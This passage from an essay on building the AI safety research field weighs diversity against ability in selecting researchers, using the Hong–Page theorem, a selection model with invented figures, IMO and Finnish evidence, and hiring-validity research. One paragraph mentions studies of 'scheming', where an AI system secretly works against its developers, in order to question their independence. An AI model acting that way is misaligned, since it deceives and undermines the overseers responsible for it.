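Solvers are drawn independently from this population, and every type has some chance of being drawn each time. With probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N₁ smaller than N, such that N₁ solvers drawn at random do better than the best N₁ out of N.

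In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked the theorem in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, using a die to explain its proof. If there are six types of solver, one for each face, fifty throws will almost certainly include all six, and together the six can always reach the best solution, x\*. Ten thousand throws will almost certainly include at least fifty copies of the best type, so the best fifty solvers are all copies of it and get stuck wherever one of them would. She concluded that the theorem is trivial, because it compares everybody working together with one person copied many times. An employer can't hire fifty people from six applicants, and ten real people painting a house would not all paint the same wall.

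She also found an error in the theorem. It fails if two solutions have equal value, because solvers can pass back and forth between them and never reach the best one. It holds again if no two solutions can tie. Her last main objection was that the random groups in the simulation owed their success to randomness rather than diversity. She built groups that scored as high as possible on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, and they did worse than a typical random group.

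Defenders of the result have answered some of these objections. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, called Thompson's criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to whether the theorem is valid, though he valued her discussion of randomness. Singer, in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, argued that her test failed because of how she measured diversity. Her measure compares two lists position by position, so it treats 5, 6, 9 and 9, 5, 6 as completely different, although they contain the same steps. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, built groups that covered as many different step lengths as possible, and these clearly beat random groups. This is a convincing answer to the objection about randomness, but it doesn't address the copies in the theorem.

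Grim and colleagues also repeated the simulation with groups of nine, and the random group won on 97.6% of 1,000 circles. But they noticed that a solver's success on one circle did not predict how it would do on the next. The "best" solvers were just lucky, whereas a real expert should do well on new problems of the same kind. So they made the circles smoother by giving neighbouring points similar values. Skill then began to carry over between circles, and beyond moderate smoothness the group of top performers won by a small margin. Random groups regained the lead when the range of possible steps was much wider, or when all members searched at once and then continued from the best point found. Random groups also had an advantage when groups were larger, and mixed groups often did better than either kind.

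Others trust the models even less. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) contains a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity, under assumptions its author considers more realistic. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models can't reliably show when.

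Hong and Page's result still supports the modest point that the best group need not consist of the best individuals, because a person's value depends partly on what their colleagues can already do. A safety team with nine excellent interpretability researchers may gain more from a good cryptographer than from a tenth interpretability researcher. But Hong and Page compared groups of the same size whose members were all capable, so their result is about whom to choose and gives no direct reason to choose more people or accept weak ones. They also wrote about differences in how people approach problems, which may or may not go with differences of sex or ethnicity.

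Whether even this modest point applies to safety research depends on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier findings that diversity matters more than ability when a group estimates a quantity, but less when it solves hard technical or mathematical problems. The evidence on creative problem solving was unclear. Alignment involves both proofs and finding a good way to state the question, so different parts of it may need different teams.

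### A small community that checks its own ideas

Even without the theorem, there are reasons to worry that AI safety researchers think too much alike. Many of them and their funders live and work in a few places in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Transformer, an AI publication whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving, describes a "small, homogeneous community" in which friends, partners and former colleagues fund, hire and assess one another. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for his own research team, explained that this happens without bad intent because it is much easier to take someone he knows than to check a stranger from the internet.

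The article gives examples of the problems this may cause. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore existing work and rediscover its methods. Other researchers have compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, to the ape language research of the 1970s, where scientists who hoped to find language read too much into what they saw. They noted that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the papers claiming to find scheming, and that these authors already expected very powerful AI soon. The findings may still be right, but this is a good reason to have other people repeat them.

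Independent checks of alignment research appear to be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers, the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie coded them all himself. The test would also miss any replication that came out after the paper. Still, more researchers could usefully check other people's results, which requires care and independence more than exceptional originality.

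A field of 2,000 researchers could be as uniform as one of 600 if the new people come through the same fellowships and depend on the same funders. Wentworth wanted to keep his physicists apart from the existing community for much the same reason. Recruiters who want variety should look first in university departments and countries where few people have heard of MATS.

### Supporters and researchers

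Some calls for wider participation seek members of the public rather than more researchers. In April 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that the field had relied too long on a small circle of researchers, executives and policymakers, and now needed ordinary people. A protest outside Anthropic's office that March had drawn at most a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, although polls showed widespread public unease about AI. The article recommended that safety advocates take up worries such as job losses and surveillance, and give up some control over their message, to build a coalition that politicians would notice.

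This is a case for more supporters, and it could be right even if the field already had enough researchers. A voter can press for a law on AI testing without having a mentor or knowing how to test a model. Politicians are also more likely to act when more people ask them to, whereas a technical problem doesn't become easier because more people want it solved. Rodriguez's appeal is for both supporters and researchers, since much of the work she lists is campaigning for state laws, influencing companies and informing the public. Someone who responds by joining a campaign may do a lot of good, but the research organisations she describes will still be looking for people.

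## The view that both matter, worked through in numbers

Some people who want the field to grow also think ability matters a great deal. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* calls for more people "across the board" and adds that talent is often heavy-tailed, meaning a small share of people produce a large share of the results. These two claims fit together if ability and headcount multiply each other. In the simplest version, progress is the average output per researcher times the number of researchers, so doubling the average adds more in a large field than in a small one, and adding people who produce almost nothing makes little difference.

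An organisation choosing from a fixed pool can't raise both the number of people it accepts and their average ability, because each extra person scores slightly lower than the one before. We can use a small model to work out when the extra people are worth the lower average. All of its inputs are invented for illustration, so we can use it to identify which facts would settle the dispute, but not to establish those facts.

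### The model

Suppose 10,000 people apply for research places. Their ability follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (SD) of 1. "Ability" in this model covers everything about a person that affects their research, including knowledge and persistence, so it is broader than *g*. Someone with ability *a* produces

output = exp(b × a)

where exp(x) means the number 2.718 raised to the power x, and b measures how steeply output rises with ability. A person of average ability produces 1 unit whatever b is. Someone two SD above average produces 2.7 units if b is 0.5, and 20 units if b is 1.5.

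This curve is a natural choice if research consists of several steps that multiply. A researcher has to find a good problem, pick a method, get the experiment to work, interpret the result and persuade other people of it. Someone who is twice as good as a colleague at all five steps then produces 32 times as much. Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, found that some scientists published at least fifty times as fast as others. Gwern's *Leaky Pipelines* points out that such a gap would be odd if output itself followed a bell curve, because the best researchers would have to be many SD above the norm. In the model, a fiftyfold gap requires people to be 2.6 SD apart if b is 1.5, and 7.8 SD apart if b is 0.5. Shockley's finding is at most weak evidence for the higher value, because papers are a poor measure of progress and some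 of the gap must come from luck, seniority and the laboratory someone works in.

The organisation can't see ability, so it ranks applicants by a test. The test's predictive validity, r, is the correlation between test scores and ability, from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. The organisation accepts the top share p of applicants. The cutoff c is the score that exactly this share exceeds, in SD above the average: 2.33 for the top 1% and 1.75 for the top 4%. The people it accepts then have

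mean output = exp(b²/2) × Φ(rb − c) / p

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. The first part, exp(b²/2), is the mean output of the whole pool. It is above 1 because a few very productive people pull up the average. The rest of the formula gives the benefit of selection. If the test is useless, r is 0 and Φ(−c) equals p, so the people accepted are no better than a random draw.

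For example, take a perfect test, b = 0.5 and the top 1%. The pool's mean output is exp(0.125), or 1.133. Φ(0.5 − 2.326) is 0.0339, and dividing it by 0.01 gives 3.39. The mean output of the top 1% is therefore 1.133 × 3.39, or 3.84.

### Accepting 100 people or 400

The table compares an organisation that accepts 100 of the 10,000 applicants with one that lowers its admission standard and accepts 400. The last two columns show what the larger group achieves relative to the smaller one.

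| b | r | Mean output of 100 | Mean output of 400 | Total output | Progress, allowing for duplication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.84 | 2.99 | 3.1 times | +56% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 62.9 | 30.9 | 2.0 times | −2% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.67 | 1.55 | 3.7 times | +85% |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 9.33 | 7.45 | 3.2 times | +60% |

With a perfect test and b = 0.5, the mean falls by about a fifth and the total triples. With b = 1.5, the mean halves, but the total still nearly doubles. In this model, the larger group always produces more in total, because nobody's output is negative. Someone who thinks growth slows a field must therefore believe that researchers duplicate or get in the way of one another's work.

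The last column makes a rough allowance for this by defining progress as mean output times the square root of headcount. A group of 100 then counts as 10 and a group of 400 as 20, so four times the people count for only twice as much. With a perfect test and b = 1.5, the larger group does 2% worse than the smaller one. The case for hard selection is strongest when ability matters a great deal, the organisation can identify it, and extra people add little.

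The square root discounts everyone's work equally, so a brilliant result counts for half as much in the group of 400 as in the group of 100. That is too pessimistic if the newcomers mostly duplicate each other's work and don't interfere with the best people.

A realistic test changes the result a lot. With b = 1.5 and r = 0.3, the larger group gains 60%, although ability matters as much as before. The organisation that accepts only 100 people turns away many who are just as good as those it takes, because a high bar on a weak test mostly selects people who are good at the test or lucky on the day.

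Estimates of how well real selection measures work differ widely. In a published chat with Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, passed on a claim that scientists' IQ might correlate with their job success at 0.6 or more. With r at 0.6 and b at 1.5, the larger group would gain 28%.

### Where the balance tips

The square root is only one guess about duplication, so we can instead calculate how much quadrupling the headcount must multiply progress, before accounting for any fall in quality, for the larger group to do better. With a perfect test, the factor must be at least 2.04 if b = 1.5 and 1.29 if b = 0.5. With the weak test, it must be at least 1.25 if b = 1.5 and 1.08 if b = 0.5.

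So two people can agree that output is extremely unequal and still disagree about how much growth must add to be worthwhile. Someone who trusts the test will favor growth only if four times as many people are worth more than twice as much, while someone who doesn't trust it will accept a gain of a quarter. Examples of how much more the best researchers produce, which take up much of this debate, bear only on b. Someone who doubts that more people speed up the work at all can reject growth however good the test is, and evidence about duplication would be more likely to change their mind than evidence about interviews.

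The model also allows a rough comparison between funding more people and funding better selection. Suppose the organisation accepts 100 of its 10,000 applicants and b is 1.5. Improving the test from r = 0.3 to r = 0.4 raises progress by 39%. With the old test, the organisation would have to accept about 260 people to gain as much. If each researcher costs $100,000 a year, the extra 160 people cost $16 million a year, so better selection would be cheaper in the first year as long as assessment cost less than $1,600 per applicant. But if b is 0.5, the better test raises progress by only 13%, and accepting 400 people with the old test raises it by 85%. Better selection is worth a lot when people differ greatly in output and current methods can still improve.

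### Enlarging the pool

The organisation could also get 400 researchers by attracting 40,000 applicants of the same quality and keeping its cutoff at 2.33. Mean output stays the same, so total output quadruples, and progress doubles even after the allowance for duplication. This holds for every row of the table, so enlarging the pool is always better than lowering the cutoff if finding and assessing the extra applicants costs nothing.

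The gain is smaller if the new applicants are weaker. Suppose the extra 30,000 are on average half an SD less able, and b is 1.5. With a perfect test, only 71 of them pass, but they produce 57 units each, nearly as much per person as the original 100, and progress rises by 26%.

With the weak test (r = 0.3), 199 of the weaker newcomers pass. They produce 4.7 units each, about half as much as the people accepted from the original pool, and progress rises by 16%. The average quality of the organisation's researchers falls by a third, even though its bar hasn't changed. Anyone who promises to grow the field "at the same bar" therefore needs to show that the test works.

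### The best person in the pool

So far the model has added up everyone's work. Some people who favour hard selection would object that some problems can be solved only by the ablest researcher, however much work everyone else does. On this view, the reason to enlarge the pool is to find someone abler than the current best researcher.

Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives a general formula for a person's expected position in a ranked group. For the best of n people it becomes

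expected best = n × ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and the integral runs over all values of x. At each level of ability x, φ(x) describes how likely one person is to be there, and Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that the other n − 1 people are all below that level. The n in front allows for any of them being the best. The integral has no simple solution, but *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, a paper on extreme values in samples from a bell curve, gives a formula that works for samples of up to 100 million: (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, where ln is the natural logarithm.

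The best person in a pool of 1,000 is expected to be about 3.2 standard deviations (SD) above average. This rises to about 3.9 SD in a pool of 10,000, 4.2 in a pool of 40,000, and only 4.9 in a pool of a million. Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives a simple upper limit of √(2 ln n) SD for a pool of n people, which grows more and more slowly as n increases.

Small gains in ability can still matter. Going from 1,000 applicants to 10,000 raises the best applicant's ability by about 0.6 SD, which would be 9 points on an IQ scale. At b = 0.5, this person produces about a third more than the best of the smaller pool, and at b = 1.5, two and a half times as much. So someone who believes in rare genius has a good reason to want far more people to apply, even if they don't want many more places.

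The organisation still has to recognise the best person. Gwern notes that the top scorer on one measure is rarely the best on another, even when the two are closely related, and is less likely to be the best as the group grows. If the measure used for selection correlates with ability at r = 0.3, the top scorer out of 10,000 has an expected ability of only about 1.2 SD above the mean, compared with 3.9 SD for the most able person.

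A lower bar can help here. With this weak test, the most able of the 10,000 has about an 11% chance of being among 100 people accepted, and a 27% chance of being among 400. Enlarging the pool to 40,000 at the old bar produces a slightly better best person, but that person has only a 13% chance of being accepted. So someone who thinks everything depends on one exceptional researcher, and doesn't trust the tests, should favour a lower bar. With a perfect test this argument fails, because the best person always gets a place.

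### What the model omits

The exponential curve is itself a guess. In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley sort the distributions of individual output into four types, and the log-normal distribution that this model produces is only one of them. Another is the power law, in which extreme producers are even more common, so selecting hard on a good test would help even more. The other two types are distributions whose tails thin out exponentially and symmetrical distributions such as the bell curve. In both, there is less to gain from finding the very best people.

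The model also treats researchers as differing only in ability. In a discussion of *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, its author agreed that adding more people of the same kind has diminishing returns, but argued that a mixed team multiplies its members' work. The author gave the example of a team with five "iterators", who run and refine experiments, one "amplifier", who manages and communicates, and one "connector", who links theory to experiment. A single ranking of applicants would not show what each would add to such a team.

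The model also leaves out the time that research leads spend on supervision. MATS has acknowledged other possible downsides of rapid growth. Newcomers may outnumber the available jobs, weaken the field's thinking by bringing in naive or overly deferential views, or advance capabilities. If some newcomers make AI systems more powerful faster than they make them safe, their output is negative, and lowering the bar could reduce even the total output, reversing a result in the table.

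Institutional capacity may be scarcer than either ability or headcount. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a position paper about using AI systems for alignment research, argues that institutional capacity limits such work more than intelligence does. If the same is true of human researchers, a field that can't review, share or act on results will lose some of the benefit of both better selection and growth.

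## How well ability predicts research output, and who is overlooked

Everyone in this dispute agrees that some researchers produce far more than others. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted papers by chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly 1/n² of the number with one. For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 had two, 11 had three and one had ten. If the pattern held exactly and nobody wrote more than 100 papers, 61% of authors would write a single paper, and the 6% who wrote ten or more would produce 45% of all papers.

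A gap in output this large could arise even among equally able researchers, if success makes further success more likely. Suppose that after one paper, each researcher has a 1/2 chance of ever writing another. After two papers the chance is 2/3, and after n papers it is n/(n + 1). The share who stop at exactly n papers is then 1/(n(n + 1)), which for large n is almost the same as Lotka's 1/n². Early luck or a well-funded laboratory could have this effect. So we can't learn from paper counts alone how much ability matters. To find out, someone has to measure ability before careers begin and compare it with output a few decades later.

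### Differences among very able teenagers

The psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Researchers gave the mathematics part of the SAT, a university entrance test for 17-year-olds, to American children of about 12 or 13 who were already near the top of their year. Ordinary school tests can't separate such children because nearly all of them get nearly everything right, but the harder test spread out their scores. Researchers have since followed thousands of them into middle age. Within the top 1%, children in the highest quarter went on to earn more doctorates, publish more scientific papers and obtain more patents than those in the lowest quarter.

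This is evidence against the idea that ability stops mattering above some threshold. It is weaker evidence about *g*, because the test measured mathematical reasoning at an age when some children had been taught much more than others. The sample also included only children whose families were interested enough to enter them for the test.

In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) studied a more able group, all 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) between 1981 and 2000. Each country sends up to six school pupils, who attempt six problems worth seven points each. The average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11. Agarwal and Gaule recorded who had since taken a doctorate in mathematics, what they had published by 2015 and how often it had been cited. They also recorded who had spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians,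 an honour in the field, or won a Fields Medal, one of the highest awards in mathematics.

The participants had published more than 15,000 mathematics papers, an average of about three each. But only 22% had a doctorate in mathematics, so a minority probably wrote most of the papers, and much of the inequality reflects who chose to become a mathematician.

Agarwal and Gaule then estimated how each outcome changed with the score, comparing people from the same country and allowing for differences between years. The table shows what their figures imply for someone who scored one standard deviation (11 points) more than another participant. The last column converts these figures into approximate correlations.

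| Outcome | All participants | Increase for 11 more points | Approximate correlation with score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | 11 percentage points | 0.3 |
| Speaker at the International Congress | 1% | 1.1 percentage points | 0.1 |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | 0.3 percentage points | below 0.1 |

Participants who scored eleven points higher were roughly twice as likely to speak at the Congress, and scores on the hardest problems predicted later success better than scores on the easier ones. Agarwal and Gaule's graphs show no point beyond which higher scores stop predicting more success. The correlations look weak by comparison, which is normal for rare outcomes. So few people win a Fields Medal that even the best scorers usually don't, and knowing someone's score makes predictions about their career only slightly more accurate.

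The most quoted result is that, among people with a doctorate in mathematics, IMO gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the ten leading departments. This compares 145 gold medallists with about 9,000 graduates, and only about nine people in the whole study won a Fields Medal, so the true ratio could easily be 25 or 100. Someone looking for a future Fields medallist should certainly start with IMO gold medallists, but should expect nearly all of them not to win. Even if all nine winners had been gold medallists, more than 90% of the 145 would not have won a Fields Medal.

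A high score might also help a career directly, by giving a teenager confidence or a place at a better university. Agarwal and Gaule concede that they can't test this for scores, but in an appendix they compare people who narrowly won a medal with people who narrowly missed one, which can isolate the effect of the medal.

The study supports choosing AI safety researchers by mathematical skill, at least for work that resembles mathematics. Agarwal and Gaule define talent as problem-solving capacity in the teenage years and take no position on how much of it is innate. They point out that IMO problems are known to have solutions and that contestants must find them in a few hours without help. A logician working on one of Levine's open problems does something similar over a longer period. Working out what the alignment problem consists of is a rather different task, and IMO results are little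 evidence of who is good at it.

### Intelligence and invention in Finland

Finland tests its military conscripts on numerical, verbal and visuospatial reasoning (picking the piece that completes a pattern), so it has intelligence scores for a large part of its male population. In *Parental Education and Invention*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2023) joined these scores to tax, census and patent records. Their full sample had 1.45 million people born from the 1950s to 1981, of whom 9,844 had at least one European patent. They had test scores for only some of the men and none of the women, because the usable army data begin with the conscripts of 1982, when women could not serve.

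Agarwal and Gaule describe an earlier paper by the same team as finding a significant but relatively weak correlation between visuospatial IQ and becoming an inventor. We would expect a weak correlation even if ability mattered a good deal, because fewer than one person in a hundred invents anything. If 0.6% of the population were inventors, but 6% of those in the top 1% for IQ were, people in the top 1% would be ten times as likely as the average person to be inventors, yet the correlation between being in that group and being an inventor would be only 0.07.

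A weak correlation in the general population doesn't show that ability is unimportant. But the Finnish data also give little support for hard selection, because most research-minded people never file a patent, the typical patent is a modest improvement to a product, and the IQ score comes from one kind of puzzle.

### Why a test looks weaker among people who passed it

For about a century, psychologists have studied how well employers predict candidates' performance over the next few years. They report predictive validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later performance, which is usually measured by a supervisor's rating. If scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, the higher scorer of two random candidates gets the better rating about two times in three when the validity is 0.5, and about three times in five when it is 0.3.

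Researchers can only observe job performance in people who got the job, which creates a problem called range restriction. Suppose test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with performance among all applicants, and a firm hires the top 10% on that test. The standard deviation of scores among those hired is only 41% of that among applicants, and the correlation between score and performance falls to 0.23. The test is as good as before, but the people hired have similar scores, so their performance differs mainly for other reasons.

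Psychologists can correct for this if they know how much the range has shrunk. The standard formula is

corrected validity = r × u / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

where r is the correlation among the people hired and u is the applicants' standard deviation divided by that of the people hired. In this example r is 0.23 and u is 1/0.41, or about 2.4, and the formula gives back the original 0.5.

A wrong u makes the correction inaccurate. Many validation studies are "concurrent", meaning that researchers test people who already work for a firm, which may have hired them without using the test. Suppose the firm chose the top 10% of applicants by interview, and interview ratings correlate at 0.3 with the test. The employees' test scores would then have 96% of the applicants' spread, so the validity would need almost no correction. Applying the u of 2.4 anyway would turn a validity of 0.23 into 0.5.

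Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that earlier researchers had overcorrected in this way for decades. In their recalculation, most of the top-ranked methods still ranked high, but their estimated validities fell by 0.10 to 0.20, so an earlier estimate of 0.5 would drop to between 0.3 and 0.4. They concluded that selection methods are still useful but predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought.

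The revised figures also ranked structured interviews first. In these interviews, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewers score the answers by the same rules. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 summary had treated cognitive ability as the central predictor and judged every other method by what it added. Sackett and colleagues noted that other publications had cited that summary more than 6,500 times by 2023. *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, published by SIOP, the American professional society for work psychologists, quotes Sackett calling the paper with the revised figures the most important of his career.

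In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) disputed the revision's advice to leave concurrent studies uncorrected. Critics point out that most of the new estimates are in effect uncorrected, so they would be too low if the workers in those studies had passed a demanding selection. If the firm in the example had hired by a method that correlates with the test at 0.7, the employees' scores would have only 77% of the applicants' spread, and a correction would be needed. Whether one is needed in practice depends on how firms hired their staff, often many years ago, which is hard to reconstruct. Critics also object that the revision did not allow for job complexity. If ability matters more in difficult jobs, an average across all jobs is too low for the difficult ones.

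This last objection is the most relevant to research, which is among the most complex kinds of work. It suggests that ability might predict research performance better than the revised figures imply. But for several reasons, any single measure will probably predict performance less well in AI safety than in an ordinary job.

Applicants for research places have already passed through university admissions, exams and often a doctorate, so they differ less in general ability than the wider population. This makes another test of general ability less useful for telling them apart. They may differ more in knowledge, persistence and judgement about what to work on.

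What counts as good performance is also much less clear in alignment than in a warehouse or a bank, where a supervisor can say after a year who is doing well. Wentworth and many of the people whose work he criticises would give the same alignment researcher opposite ratings. A study that measured success by papers or grants could find that a test predicts it very well, even if the test only predicts who will produce what funders like to see. Disagreement among raters also adds noise, which lowers the correlations a study can find.

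Validity measures how well a selection method predicts performance on average across everyone hired, which is useful to a firm that wants competent clerks. But a research organisation may get most of its value from one person in fifty, and a method could be good at weeding out weak applicants but useless for finding that person. The IMO results suggest that mathematical problem-solving still matters at the extreme. Structured interview scores might not, and the job-performance studies don't show whether they do.

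AI safety organisations would select people better by asking every applicant the same interview questions than by having unplanned conversations, and the switch takes little effort. Whichever side is right about range restriction, no selection method has a validity close to 1, so the selection model's results for a perfect test don't apply to any real programme.

### Equal scores and unequal careers

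Selection can miss able people because the test is inaccurate. It can also miss people who would pass, because they never apply or leave research too early. IMO scores are unusually useful for finding this second group, because a score of 30 represents the same performance by a contestant from Mali as by one from Germany.

Agarwal and Gaule grouped participants by their country's income in 2000. Those from low-income countries scored about three points more on average than those from high-income countries. But among participants with the same score in the same year, those from low-income countries were about 15 percentage points less likely than those from high-income countries to get a doctorate in mathematics. That is a large gap, given that 26% of participants from high-income countries got one. The gap was 10 points for lower-middle-income countries and 4 for upper-middle-income countries.

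Agarwal and Gaule also report that participants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations. These percentages are approximate, because the differences they found were 0.337 and 0.560 in logarithms, which correspond to reductions of 29% and 43%. Those reductions apply to publications plus one and citations plus one, since Agarwal and Gaule added one to every total to avoid taking the logarithm of zero for the many participants with no publications. The gap in doctorates is easier to interpret and is in the same direction.

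Agarwal and Gaule can't distinguish between several possible explanations. Teenagers in poorer countries may use the competition to get into a good university and have less interest in mathematics for its own sake. They may have trained harder for the contest, in which case an equal score would mean less underlying ability, although rich countries usually have better training camps. Or they may have had worse universities, less money and more pressure to earn a living.

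They checked whether the missing mathematicians had gone into other research by searching online for the current jobs of all 2,272 medallists. Those from low-income countries were 11 percentage points less likely to work in academic mathematics, and there was no clear sign that they had moved into other academic fields or into industry instead. A web search will miss people without an online profile, so some of them may well be doing valuable work that the search didn't find.

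Agarwal and Gaule estimate that if participants from all poorer countries had published at the same rate as those from rich ones, the whole group would have produced 10% more papers and received 17% more citations. This estimate is rough because it uses the same logarithms, and it leaves out people who never reached the IMO. High-income countries had about 15% of the world's population but 48% of the participants and 64% of the gold medallists. In 2018, only 10% of contestants were women.

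Within a rich country, family background has an even larger effect. A team led by Alex Bell matched American tax, school and patent records and found that children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families below the median income. Agarwal and Gaule report that the study also found that mathematics scores in third grade, at about age eight, correlated with later patents, and that patenting differed fivefold between children born in Massachusetts and in Alabama. People who might have invented something if they had grown up somewhere else became known as "Lost Einsteins".

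Finland's gap between rich and poor families is about as large as the tenfold American one, although its incomes are much more equal and its universities charge no fees, so the high cost of American education may not explain the gap. Aghion and colleagues found that most of the Finnish gap disappears when they compare children whose parents have similar education. To test whether parents' education itself makes the difference, they used the distance from a parent's birthplace to the nearest university when the parent was 19. People who grow up near a university are more likely to attend one, so this distance creates almost accidental differences in education. They found that having a parent with a master's degree greatly raises a child's chance of becoming an inventor.

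This method assumes that living near a university affects the next generation only through the parents' education. That is questionable, because university towns differ from remote villages in many ways. Aghion and colleagues controlled for the characteristics of each municipality and used the opening of new universities, and got similar results for the men whose IQ scores they had. They also found that the effect of parents' education became much weaker after Finland replaced its selective schools with comprehensive ones in the early 1970s. So at least some of the people the old system overlooked could have become inventors.

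AI safety organisations can't reform school systems, but they can reach people who have already shown exceptional ability and lack a way into research. Agarwal and Gaule's results suggest that there are a number of such people. Fellowships that pay a living wage and help with visas would be a natural way to reach them, and this approach is compatible with setting a very high bar for ability.

### Machine learning talent inside consulting firms

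Overlooked people may also be much closer at hand. In *How much technical talent is there*, a study paid for by the safety funder Coefficient Giving, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked for them in IT consulting companies. The team screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 that offered machine learning (ML) services and employed about 3.27 million people in total. They then estimated how many of those employees could do technical ML research, which they defined by skills such as training a language model from scratch, turning a written method into working code and finding out why a training run failed.

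They estimated that there were about 1,100 such people (80% interval: 252 to 3,165), nearly twice McAleese's count of technical safety researchers. About four fifths of the estimated 1,100 worked at just 81 of the firms, and the team found nobody at almost a third of the firms.

The team got this number by judging LinkedIn profiles with three keyword filters and three language models. To check the method, two people rated 585 profiles by hand. Combined, the filters and models identified 79% of the people the raters considered qualified, and wrongly accepted about 7% of the others.

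An error rate of 7% is a serious problem when qualified people are rare. Before looking at any profile, the team assumed that 0.1% of staff would qualify at firms with more than 10,000 employees, and 10% at firms with fewer than 100. With the error rates above, someone the method accepts at one of the largest firms has only about a 1% chance of being qualified, compared with 54% at one of the small firms. So the estimate for the largest firms, which supply about 400 of the 1,100, depends heavily on the 0.1% assumption.

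A test on AI companies shows how much the method's assumptions matter. The method estimated that only 9 of 2,000 people at Anthropic were qualified, which is implausible. Schons and colleagues blame the lack of language-model ratings for that company and assumptions designed for consultancies. But OpenAI had those ratings, and the combined method still estimated only 96 qualified people there, although each of the three language models accepted at least 397. The consultancy assumptions therefore seem to be the main problem, and the method probably undercounts firms that have many more qualified people than the team expected.

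The filters may also overlook the people a wider search is meant to find. The qualified profiles used to build them included staff from AI companies and small alignment organisations, so phrases such as "mats scholar", "interpretability" and "research scientist" counted in someone's favour. One filter rejected profiles that mentioned a certificate or Udemy, which sells cheap online courses. Such a filter will tend to miss a self-taught engineer whose work is as good but whose profile looks different. The company search was also only in English.

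The most useful part of the study was a paid three-day trial, which did not depend on profiles. The team approached 97 companies, more than half of them from outside the list of 403. Twenty applied, and eight took part in the summer of 2025. Each company assigned the equivalent of two full-time people to a real research task, which was to extend a method of "unlearning", meant to remove chosen knowledge from a language model, and add it to an existing research codebase. Two ML researchers scored the results, giving most weight to whether the code was correct and whether others could reproduce the experiments.

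Three of the eight companies scored above 90% and earned a recommendation for safety work, two earned a conditional recommendation, and three failed. Eight companies are far too few to estimate a success rate, especially since the team had already screened them by application and interview. But the three high scores show that some people outside the field can complete a demanding technical task without a long introduction. The team gave the same task to two AI systems, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which scored between 30% and 40%. Those systems are now more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems could do.

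A trial like this is close to the actual work, so it seems more trustworthy than a profile or a reputation, but it is expensive. The companies charged $45 to $350 an hour, apart from two that worked for free. At those rates, two people working eight hours a day for three days would cost about $2,000 to $17,000. An organisation can afford that for a shortlist but not for thousands of applicants.

The trial measured how well people carry out a task somebody else has chosen. Even the strongest companies wanted an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to decide what the research should achieve. The study therefore found people who could work for research leads, but no new leads.

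### How a fellowship could test its own selection

None of the research above followed applicants to an AI safety fellowship to see whether those with the highest scores did the best work. Schons and colleagues don't compare their trial scores with the quality of later projects, and the remark that IQ predicts little among ML4Good's recruits came without figures. This is weak evidence for deciding who enters the field, and a fellowship with good records could provide better evidence.

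The obvious study is to correlate past fellows' application scores with independent ratings of their research a few years later. But accepted fellows have a narrower range of scores than applicants do, which weakens the correlation. Suppose scores would correlate at 0.4 with later ratings among all applicants, which would make the assessment a good one, and the programme accepts the top 5%. Among the fellows, the correlation would be only 0.16. A programme would need about 300 fellows to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from zero by the usual statistical standard. A fellowship with 30 places a year would need ten years of data, and might conclude before then that its assessment was worthless. MATS, which according to Schons and colleagues has supported several hundred people since 2021, may be large enough if it kept its scoring consistent.

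Following up rejected applicants as well would restore most of the range. Agarwal and Gaule could do this for the IMO because they traced everyone who competed, including the half who won no medal. But a fellowship gives people a mentor, contacts and a line on their CV, so the accepted applicants would probably do better than the rejected ones even if the programme had chosen them at random. A programme could separate the effect of the fellowship from that of ability by drawing lots among applicants close to the bar and comparing how the winners and losers do afterwards.

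The ratings would need as much care as the scores. If the raters all share one view of alignment, the study will show only whether the fellowship selects people who agree with that view. Several raters with different views, who don't know the applicants' original scores, could at least show which judgements about good research they share.

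## Whether more researchers make the work go faster

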